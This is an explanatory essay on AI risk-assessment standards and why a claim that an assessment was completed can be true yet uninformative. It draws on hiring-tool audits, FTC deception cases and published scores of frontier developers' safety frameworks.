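# Standards for AI risk assessment and the problem of unverifiable assessment claims

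## What counts as an AI risk assessment, and what would a standard settle?

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to identify what could go wrong with an AI system and to estimate how likely and how severe each failure would be. Developers do these assessments before releasing a product, customers ask for them before buying one, and some laws now require them. A developer that has done one usually announces it in a single sentence, such as "we completed a risk assessment" (or "impact assessment" or "audit"). That sentence is an assessment claim, a public or contractual statement that an assessment took place, with or without its results.

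When a developer claims to have assessed an AI system's risks, the wording gives readers very little information about what the developer did. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found no single standardised process for assessing AI risks and no common vocabulary. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably.

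Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the differences. An employer with 2,000 applications for one post feeds in the CVs, and the tool ranks them by score. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a guide for employers who buy such tools, describes how they can go wrong. Makers often train them on past hiring records, so a tool can reproduce the prejudices of earlier recruiters. A tool that marks down gaps in employment will especially disadvantage parents, carers and people with long-term illnesses.

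### Assessment, evaluation, audit and certification

Risk assessments usually have five components, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to respond, monitoring them and reporting them to others. For the CV-ranking tool, a team might note that career gaps lower an applicant's score, judge how often this happens and how much it harms people, decide to remove dates from CVs, and set a date to review the risk. All of this takes judgement, and the result depends heavily on a question the institute puts first, "a risk to who?" A developer thinking of its own business will list lawsuits and bad press, while an applicant would list missing out on an interview, and either list counts as a risk assessment.

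Impact assessments are broader than risk assessments. They cover benefits as well as harms, to individuals, groups and society, and often involve consulting the people affected. The UK government advises employers to do one before buying a tool, based on the kind they want, and another before putting it into use, based on the one they bought. An impact assessment of the ranking tool might cover how a town's job market would change if every large employer there bought the same product, which a list of product failures would probably not include. In practice, risk and impact assessments overlap, and organisations often do one as part of the other.

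An evaluation is narrower than either: it is a test of what the system does. One common test for hiring tools compares selection rates. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio:

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

US employment discrimination tests generally flag ratios below 0.8, Bogen notes, and tests of statistical significance follow if the matter goes to court. A ratio of 0.70 is therefore a warning, but it is only one input to a risk assessment because it doesn't show how many people the tool will affect, how much losing an interview would harm them, or whether the tool behaves the same way elsewhere. In one of the UK government's illustrative cases, a ranking tool performs 20% worse in an employer's pilot than in the tests shown before purchase. The supplier thinks the most likely reason is that the employer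 labelled its data differently.

"Audit" has the strictest formal definition of these words. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an audit as gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements. Those requirements have to be set before the audit begins. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also ties the word to predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Everyday usage is looser. The UK government describes a "bias audit" as a process for finding out whether a system's inputs or outcomes contain bias, and its definition includes no pass mark. Without one, a bias audit looks more like an evaluation in ISO/IEC's terms.

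Audits of hiring tools show what an audit gains from criteria set in advance. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited consenting developers and providers of recruitment software against data protection law. The auditors made 296 recommendations and found weaknesses that included unnecessary collection of personal data, according to *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* reports that many providers monitored accuracy and bias and corrected problems, but some lacked accuracy testing.

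Certification is a formal statement by an independent body, made after the checking, that something fulfils the requirements. When a developer makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Each statement has a scope, the things and characteristics it covers, which readers easily overlook. A company can hold a certificate for how it manages AI in general, but an applicant learns almost nothing from it about whether the ranking tool treats her fairly.

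### Who assesses, and how wide the question is

First-party assessments come from the developer, second-party assessments from a customer or contractor with a stake in the matter, and third-party assessments from an independent outsider. Definitions vary for contractors. Suppose the maker of the ranking tool hires a consultancy to assess it. ISO/IEC count the work as first-party if the consultancy acts on the maker's behalf and under its control, and reserve "second-party" for people with a user's interest, such as the employer buying the tool. Bogen reports a usage in which any reviewer under contract to the company being reviewed is second-party, and the same consultancy could well be called "third-party" in a press release.

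The terms of an audit's contract are more informative than a label for its independence. Bogen compares two outside audits of hiring algorithms and puts both in the same middle band of independence. HireVue, which sold assessments based on video interviews, retained the auditing company ORCAA. HireVue published the report behind a legal agreement, and the report did not state how much influence HireVue had over how the findings were described. The hiring company pymetrics worked with academic researchers, who made public their contract, audit protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a research grant before they delivered results. The contract barred pymetrics from editing or holding back findings except to protect proprietary information, which did not include the findings themselves. Other scholars still criticised apparent conflicts of interest.

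Independence is one of two scales in Bogen's scheme. The other is the scope of the inquiry, which runs through four bands from broad to narrow:

- Exploratory work looks for harms nobody has listed yet. For the ranking tool, it might mean interviewing rejected applicants and recruiters.
- Structured work goes through a set list of harms, such as the rights in a human rights charter.
- Focused work studies one harm in depth, for instance how the tool and the recruiters who use it treat disabled applicants.
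- Specific work measures one thing against a benchmark or requirement, as the impact ratio does.

An open-ended inquiry lets the assessor avoid awkward topics, while a narrow one can miss every harm except the one it measures. The UK government (2021) similarly distinguished compliance assurance from "risk assurance", which is more open-ended and needs considerable judgement about which risks to consider. It added that risk assurance does not strictly require independence. All of these activities can be called risk assessment.

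### Seven things a reader has to know

An assessment claim starts to mean something once the reader can answer seven questions.

1. Which system, and which version? Developers update software constantly, and a result for last year's ranking model may not hold for this year's.
2. Which harms, and to whom? An assessment of the developer's legal exposure can leave applicants out altogether.
3. Which criteria and thresholds? Bogen advises assessors to set the worrying result before the test, since otherwise they have room to explain away whatever comes out.
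4. Which methods? A discussion among colleagues and a statistical test on thousands of CVs are both methods.
5. Which evidence and access? An outsider who sees only the tool's rankings can find that they pass a statistical test for bias and still miss that the tool reaches them through stereotypes.
6. Who assessed, and who paid? The answer should include who controlled the questions and the wording of the findings.
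7. What did they find, and what did they publish? The Ada Lovelace Institute found that private companies are inconsistent about publishing findings, or even the fact that an assessment took place.

The questions depend on one another. Readers can learn little from a threshold without knowing the method behind the number, or from a published result without knowing which version produced it.

### Two developers, one sentence

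Two hypothetical companies sell the same applicant-ranking tool. At Developer A, a product manager fills in a one-page checklist in an afternoon. The completed page lists three risks (a data breach, an outage and a discrimination complaint), each with one line of mitigation and a rating of "acceptable". At Developer B, the data team runs the tool on 6,000 past applications and compares shortlisting rates between groups. Both companies then write on their websites, "We completed a risk assessment."

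| What a reader has to know | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "Our ranking product" | Version 3.2, as sold to two named employers |
| Harms and people | Harms to the company | Unfair rejection of women and of disabled applicants |
| Criteria and thresholds | None | Impact ratio of at least 0.8, fixed before the test |
| Methods | Yes-or-no questions | Comparison of shortlisting rates |
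| Evidence and access | The manager's own knowledge | 6,000 applications and full access to the tool |
| Who assessed, who paid | Own staff, own money | Own staff, own money |
| Findings and publication | All risks "acceptable"; nothing published | Women 0.92, disabled applicants 0.64; full report published |

Developer B found that its tool shortlisted 25% of applicants without a disability and 16% of those with one, which is a serious problem. The company now sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer, a remedy that also appears in one of the UK government's examples. Its test also has gaps, because it covered only two employers, a small sample, and did not look at age.

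Neither company has lied. The UK guide describes a risk assessment as a process for identifying potential risks and planning mitigations, which should produce a list of risks, specific mitigations and a decision on which risks are acceptable. Developer A can plausibly claim that its page has all three. The definition sets no minimum depth, so it covers both the afternoon's checklist and the test on 6,000 applications. Both companies did the work themselves, so independence doesn't distinguish them. If Developer A paid a consultant to fill in the same page, it could truthfully call the assessment "external" and would then seem more careful than the other company.

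An employer considering buying the tool can ask for the documents, as the guide recommends. Developer A would have one page to send. The applicants the tool ranks usually have no such leverage and see only the sentence.

### What different standards would settle

A standard could make the sentence tell readers more, though how much depends on the kind of standard. *8 ways to read and understand standards better*, from BSI, the UK's national standards body, explains that in a specification "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A guidance standard consists of recommendations, while a requirements standard has terms that a company can meet or fail. Only a document with requirements can support certification, according to *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, an ISO page on standards for management systems. If a guidance standard recommends that developers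 consider testing on real applicant data, Developer A can consider it, decide against it, and still say that it followed the standard. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI impact assessment, is a guidance standard.

Requirements can apply to a process or to an outcome. A process standard might require a developer to record its risks and have a director sign the record. Developer A would need only a director's signature to conform. A stricter process standard could require a test on at least 1,000 real applications, which the checklist would not satisfy. But a developer could run that test, find a ratio of 0.64, file the result and still conform, because a pure process standard requires only that the developer follow the procedure.

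An outcome standard sets the limit itself, for example an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group. Developer B's tool would fail for disabled applicants until the company fixed it, and Developer A would have no number to report. Everyone would have to agree on the measurement, because Developer B's ratios could change if "shortlisted" meant the top 20 applicants rather than the top 200. Bogen describes a real dispute over measurement in lending, where Upstart and the monitor reviewing its credit model reached an impasse over how to handle statistical uncertainty when looking for a less discriminatory alternative. Standards for measurement and test methods can fix how to calculate a figure and leave open what figure is good enough. UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes AI assurance toolkit and techniques* lists them separately from standards for process and for product performance.

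Standards for assessors are separate from standards for assessments. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It would help an employer choose between auditors, but it would do little about weak criteria. An accredited auditor could flawlessly check Developer A against Developer A's own one-page policy and report that the company complies. Critics call it "audit-washing" when weak or undefined audits are used to give false assurance.

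Readers would benefit most from what ISO/IEC call a conformity assessment scheme, a set of rules that describes what is being assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method. If Developer B could name such a scheme in its sentence, a reader could look up the harms, criteria and methods in one place, and perhaps the rules on evidence and assessors too. The developer would still have to state which version was assessed, who paid and what the assessment found. A scheme with an outcome limit would also have to set the maximum acceptable unfairness, which the UK guide leaves to whoever carries out the assessment.

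## How can a developer truthfully claim an assessment that proves nothing?

A claim about an assessment can mislead because it is false, describing work the developer never did or results it never got, or because it is empty, describing work that was done but established very little. Developer A's claim, "We completed a risk assessment", is true but empty. A product manager did fill in the one-page checklist, but the checklist provides no evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

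An investigator can expose a false claim by asking for the records. If the claim is true but the assessment proves nothing, the records will match it, so the investigator can object only by arguing that the assessment should have covered more, tested harder or used a stricter limit. The developer can then ask whose standard requires that.

### Ways to empty a claim

A claim can be empty even when the work behind it was careful. Developer B ran its ranking tool on 6,000 past applications and found an impact ratio of 0.92 for women and 0.64 for disabled applicants. If its managers had wanted good news, they could have tested only for sex discrimination and truthfully said, "We tested our tool for bias and it passed."

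They could also have kept quoting a good result after changing the tool. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, warned about this in its 2022 discussion paper *Auditing algorithms*. Developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and retraining can introduce new biases.

Developer B could also have chosen a convenient threshold after seeing the results. It set its limit at 0.8 before the test, but a limit of 0.6 would have let the ratio of 0.64 for disabled applicants pass. It could have changed the measure too, since dozens of fairness metrics exist and many are mathematically incompatible. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that audit firms answerable to a client choose metrics that are convenient to pass.

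A subtler method is to test too few people to reach a conclusion. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the report on HireVue's hiring software, sets out the rules HireVue used in its own bias tests. A ratio below 0.8 from a small sample counted as "inconclusive", and a robust sample needed at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. These rules are statistically reasonable, since small samples can produce extreme results by chance, and HireVue's policy was to advise clients not to reject candidates because of an inconclusive assessment. Under the same rules, a less scrupulous developer could test its tool on 40 disabled applicants and truthfully report no conclusive evidence of bias.

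The assessment itself can be weak. The DRCF describes several levels of audit, and the lightest is a review of a system's governance documents. Deeper levels test the system's outputs or examine its design. Developer B could have paid a consultant to read its fairness policy and called that an audit.

The simplest method would have been to publish the figure for women and leave out the one for disabled applicants. Reports on the most capable AI models often omit the details a reader would need to notice such choices. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed nine kinds of context, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on acknowledging their limitations (1.30) and lowest on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). They scored 0.35 on access to the model.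 These scores measure only disclosure, so some of the badly reported evaluations may have been excellent.

### The HireVue audit

HireVue sold software that scored job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. According to the trade publication HR Brew (2022), AI researchers had called its facial analysis "digital snake oil" in 2019, and the company sought independent evaluations partly to rebuild trust.

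In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software scored applicants on eight competencies, such as adaptability, and ranked them. The top group got an in-person interview, the bottom group went no further, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then worked out with HireVue which concerns were most serious and how to address them. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, although HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access.

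The audit had some practical effect. HireVue's system set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they seemed to contain too little to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because of very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue closed the gap by scoring those answers automatically. ORCAA relied on the company's word that it had made its promised changes.

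ORCAA wrote that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms and that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. In its January announcement, HireVue (2021) accurately quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues," but it also called the case "a representative use case". Anyone who wanted to compare the two documents had to sign a legal agreement first.

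Alex Engler wrote in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021) that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, and that under clear standards the work might not qualify as an audit, only as a case study or review. HireVue replied, through The Markup, that it had made the report available and had said in the press release that the audit covered one scenario. It said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took.

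Most of that reply holds up, but "representative" is harder to defend because ORCAA had expressly declined to say so. The announcement would have misled many readers even without that word. Someone who reads that an auditor reviewed a company's algorithms will probably assume the auditor tested them, but ORCAA had mainly read documents and talked to people. At pymetrics, the other hiring company discussed earlier, academic auditors analysed data and source code and examined seven models, some picked at random. A third firm, Humanly, had an outside vendor check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language. HR Brew found that all three companies considered what they did an AI audit.

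### Audit-washing, advice and assurance

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu used HireVue as one of their examples in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argue that if nothing fixes what an audit must contain, a company can get credit for being audited without doing the work, much as a polluter can gain a green reputation through trivial gestures. A poor audit is "at best meaningless", they write, and at worst it deflects attention from the harm or even excuses it. They want every audit requirement to state who audits, what they examine, why and how, including the standard they apply.

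Goodman and Tréhu's longest example shows why independence and publication may not be enough. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final 89-page report, published in 2020, was scathing. Facebook promised to adopt more of its proposals but not "every change they call for." Goodman and Tréhu accept that the auditors were independent and critical, but object that no benchmark was set in advance, so nobody could say what counted as failing the audit or what had to happen if Facebook failed.

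The DRCF put the point more bluntly: "an audit without commonly agreed standards cannot provide assurance, only advice." A company that receives advice knows what the auditor looked at and can ask questions, but assurance has to work for people who took no part in the audit. The DRCF treats audits as a response to unequal information, since developers know much more about their systems than buyers, regulators or the people affected, and advice to the developer does not narrow that gap. By this reasoning, HireVue bought useful advice and advertised it as assurance. The DRCF drew on conversations with industry, academia and civil society rather than on any test of how well audits work, so its statement is best read as an informed argument.

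### What auditors reported in 2022, and since

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) attempted the first comprehensive survey of people who work in AI auditing. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in auditing or closely related work, interviewed 10 leading figures and sent a questionnaire to contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had personally taken part in an audit.

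Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. That is probably about three people, since 43 or 46 people answered the auditors' questions for which the paper gives a count. Most respondents were in the United States, and only three auditors replied from Africa, Asia and South America combined. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but a widely used standard would have shown up in the results unless the sample was very unrepresentative.

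In the same survey, 1% of respondents called current *regulation* of AI audits sufficient, and 75% described it as "not or barely present". The 1% figure is easy to misquote as a finding about standards. The evidence on standards comes from interviews, including one with an internal audit lead at a social media company who said, "There are literally no standards".

The survey also shows how little outsiders could check. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results, although 82% agreed that auditors should publish at least something. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Forty-seven percent of respondents thought the law should define what an audit entails, while 53% thought it should only provide standards and guidelines. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, worried that a legal definition would be too narrow.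 Liz O'Sullivan, who then ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that a rule requiring "audits" would attract disingenuous businesses.

These findings are now history. Later studies have asked different questions, but they do not describe a settled profession:

- Verma and colleagues still found a lack of standardised metrics, methods and auditor training in 2025.
- *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of documents about audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor and that over half the documents specified no auditor role. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the review says more about research than about commercial practice.
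- For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), researchers invited 1,720 people to judge 43 proposed requirements for audits of robustness, which is roughly how well a system copes with errors and attacks. They received 143 replies, about 8%. In this area, researchers were still drafting requirements in summer 2026.

Even the word "assurance" has changed meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it for a proactive, potentially voluntary process meant to improve the system, which is close to what the DRCF called advice.

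### How much should a claim change a reader's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a buyer can learn from an empty claim. If 100 developers each sell a hiring tool and 30 of the tools are unsafe, a buyer who knows nothing else about a tool should put the chance that it is unsafe at 30%.

Now every developer announces "We completed a risk assessment", which takes an afternoon. The buyer still faces 30 unsafe tools out of 100. If only half of the safe developers and half of the unsafe ones make the claim, 15 of the 50 tools that carry it are unsafe, which is also 30%. The claim helps the buyer identify safer tools only if unsafe developers find it harder to make than safe ones do.

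Suppose instead that the developers must pass a standard, and that it passes 90% of safe tools and 20% of unsafe ones. Then 63 safe tools and 6 unsafe ones pass:

6 ÷ (6 + 63) = 0.087, or about 9%

A pass cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. A failure is informative too, because 24 of the 31 tools that fail (77%) are unsafe. These numbers are invented to illustrate what happens when something goes wrong. If the standard is lax and passes 80% of unsafe tools, a pass only lowers the risk from 30% to about 28%. And if developers may try three auditors and publish only the best result, an unsafe tool's chance of passing at least once rises from 20% to 49%, assuming the auditors err independently. A published pass then leaves a 17% chance that the tool is unsafe, almost double the figure with one auditor, even though each auditor is as careful as before.

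So a standard has to be one that bad systems fail. Goodman and Tréhu report that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms against a framework it had already published, and six failed. This shows that passing was not automatic, though it doesn't prove that the right six failed.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied ASB 018, a standard that looks much weaker. It covers the validation of software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA samples, which often contain DNA from several people. Before a laboratory uses such software on criminal cases, it is supposed to find out where the software stops being reliable, for instance when a sample has too many contributors or too little DNA. The researchers compared five public validation reports with the standard's formal requirements and judged that all five could count as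 compliant, but found that all five fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no limits on the software's use based on the failures they observed.

The researchers attributed this partly to the standard's wording. ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing. Even so, a judge in one US case counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's results. The study covered only five reports and did not establish that any of the software was unreliable. But it does show that a published standard can lead to empty claims of compliance, which may be more persuasive than a developer's word alone.

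### When does a thorough assessment pay?

Developers who care mainly about profit will choose a thorough assessment over a cheap one only if:

extra cost < extra value to buyers + expected penalty for the cheap one

"Extra value" here means what the developer can earn because buyers prefer a thoroughly assessed product. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what getting caught would cost.

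Suppose a checklist costs $5,000 and a thorough assessment costs $100,000. Buyers see the same claim on every developer's website, so they pay nothing more for the better work. If the checklist carries a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000. The developer who chooses it spends $95,000 less on the assessment and, after subtracting the expected loss, saves $85,000 on average.

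A standard that buyers recognise might make the thorough assessment worth an extra $70,000 in sales. Adding the $10,000 brings the total to $80,000, which is still less than $95,000. Stricter enforcement that raised the chance of a penalty to 4% would not be enough by itself either. With both changes, the total would be $110,000, making the thorough assessment the better choice financially.

The real figures are unknown, but the conditions in the first version of the example match what people in the industry describe. Engler noted that rigorous work on fairness takes expensive staff time and more representative data, while buyers struggle to tell vendors apart because every vendor makes strong claims about "unbiased models". The auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked clients' reluctance and cost as their two biggest barriers. Legal risk also deters companies. O'Neil told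 The Markup that the most common reason she lost work was lawyers' fear of finding a problem the company couldn't fix, which would end its "plausible deniability". A thorough assessor is more likely to find such a problem, and the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor.

The formula leaves out a benefit of thorough assessment, which is that it can help a developer fix its product, as HireVue did with short answers. Some developers will pay for that whether or not anyone notices, but they can get the same benefit from a private assessment without making a public claim.

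### Does the law on deception already solve this?

US law already prohibits deceptive advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied that prohibition to AI. In December 2024 it took action against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software used in home security systems. The company had advertised that its software had "zero gender or racial bias", had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had trained it on images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants of those images, and lacked evidence for the other claims. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order became final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025).

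The law works well against claims like these. In guidance to companies, the FTC (2024) said that anyone who calls a tool accurate and bias-free needs proof when making the claim, and that "Testing after the fact isn't enough." A developer that announced an assessment it had never done would have no defence.

Deception law can also apply to some vague claims. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) declined to define "bias", whose meaning he considered open to philosophical and political dispute. But he argued that because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across sexes and races. By the same reasoning, if a reasonable buyer takes "We completed a risk assessment" to mean that somebody tested the tool for discrimination, Developer A could need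 evidence of such a test.

That case would be much harder to win. Unequal error rates can contradict "zero bias" because it describes the product, whereas "we completed a risk assessment" truthfully describes something the company did. What a reasonable buyer would infer from that statement depends on what risk assessments normally contain, which nobody has settled. Developer A could also protect itself by adding that the assessment was "an internal review of key business risks", which would at least tell readers something but wouldn't make the assessment any better. The same difficulty arises under laws aimed at AI developers, such as California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, when a statement is accurate but uninformative.

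The IntelliVision settlement relies on expert agreement. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without "competent and reliable testing", which means, among other things, testing that experts in the profession generally accept as accurate and reliable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests and ranks facial recognition algorithms, but AI risk assessment in general has no comparable accepted test. The order also requires IntelliVision to document its methods, its image sources and any results that contradict its claims, which would answer several of the seven questions a reader has to ask. But the order binds only IntelliVision, and the records are for the FTC, not customers.

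The FTC later issued a policy statement explaining why it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, which concern practices that are neutral on their face but harm some groups more than others. It will still pursue intentional discrimination, and the statement does not appear to let companies advertise "zero bias" without evidence. But if a biased tool's maker has claimed only that it did an assessment, the FTC now has fewer grounds to act.

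The FTC has accepted assessments that established little. Its privacy settlements often require a company to commission an outside assessment, which checks the company against goals it set itself rather than an external standard. Goodman and Tréhu cite Chris Hoofnagle's finding that good results in these assessments bear little relation to good privacy practice. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance during a period in which courts had ruled against several of its services.

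## How much do frontier developers' own risk assessments differ?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also assess themselves largely against their own goals. They do this in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and responding to severe risks, such as a model helping someone develop biological weapons. A system card (or model card) accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Twelve companies have published frameworks since promising to do so around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Some laws now require frameworks, but each company wrote its own.

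The developers' frameworks look alike at first. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks. These are levels of ability at which a company promises to act, for example by tightening security.

The companies differ far more on how much harm is too much. xAI's limit for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". An attack that killed 500 people and caused $50 billion in damage would reach 50 times xAI's financial limit but still fall short of OpenAI's definition. None of the three states what probability of such an event it would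 accept.

### Scoring the written policies

These definitions come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and sets limits, treats them with safeguards, and governs the process (who decides and who checks).

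Each company received a score on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

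| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
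| Best practice of every peer | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied its peers' best-scoring passage on every criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median, using only commitments that some company has already made. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the study's 28% ceiling for analysis is OpenAI's own score, even though Meta did better than OpenAI at defining the risk it would tolerate.

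The gap is widest in governance, where the tools (risk committees, internal audit, a senior risk officer) have existed in banking and other industries for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, even the best practice is poor, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

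A score of 34% measures distance from an ideal that the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and describe as aspirational. The study has no pass mark, so the score is not a failing grade. Siméon Campos, the lead author of the proposal that the ideal came from, also worked on the study.

The ranking depends on the weights too. The overall score is the average of the four groups, so for Anthropic:

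(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34%

If governance didn't count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%. Someone who cares mainly about whether a company can find and measure dangers could reasonably prefer that ranking. But no plausible weighting would move Cohere near the top, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

### Policy and conduct

The scores are based on what companies wrote, so a company that ignores its own detailed promises scores well and one with careful staff but a vague policy scores badly. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, omitted them.

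The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company could earn full marks for precision by setting an exact threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. This may mean that smaller companies have better ideas, or only that ambitious promises are easy to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger them. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to be cautious about G42's ranking.

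The study is also partly out of date, because it scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence beyond the companies' frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, from safety benchmark results to whistleblower protections. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

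One of the index's six domains covers the risk assessments that companies carried out on their flagship models, rather than those they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI came out slightly ahead of the other two because it ran a broader range of tests and used more varied outside testers. The panel found "gaping holes" at xAI, including no data on whether its models could do AI research.

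These grades are expert judgements of mostly public evidence. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within each domain. Some indicators have little to do with how well a company tests its models. For example, the information-sharing domain counts whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

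For its domain on frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but had its own panel assign the grades. The panel graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-), whereas Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher. The policies had changed between the two assessments and neither gap is large, but the people who grade AI companies' risk assessments also have no agreed method.

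### Risky compared with what?

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Competitors also affect the assessments themselves, through the choice of baseline.

Developers often estimate marginal risk, the amount of risk that a model adds to some baseline. Suppose an attacker with a search engine has a 2% chance of carrying out a particular attack. A competitor's model, already on sale, raises the chance to 9%, and a new model would raise it to 10%. Then the new model adds:

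- 10% − 2% = 8 percentage points, compared with a world without AI
- 10% − 9% = 1 percentage point, compared with the competitor's model

If the developer tolerates an increase of 3 points, the new model is unacceptable by the first measure and acceptable by the second. If the competitor then withdrew its model, the new model would become unacceptable even though it hadn't changed. These numbers are invented, and companies rarely publish real ones. But a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret the words "no significant increase in risk".

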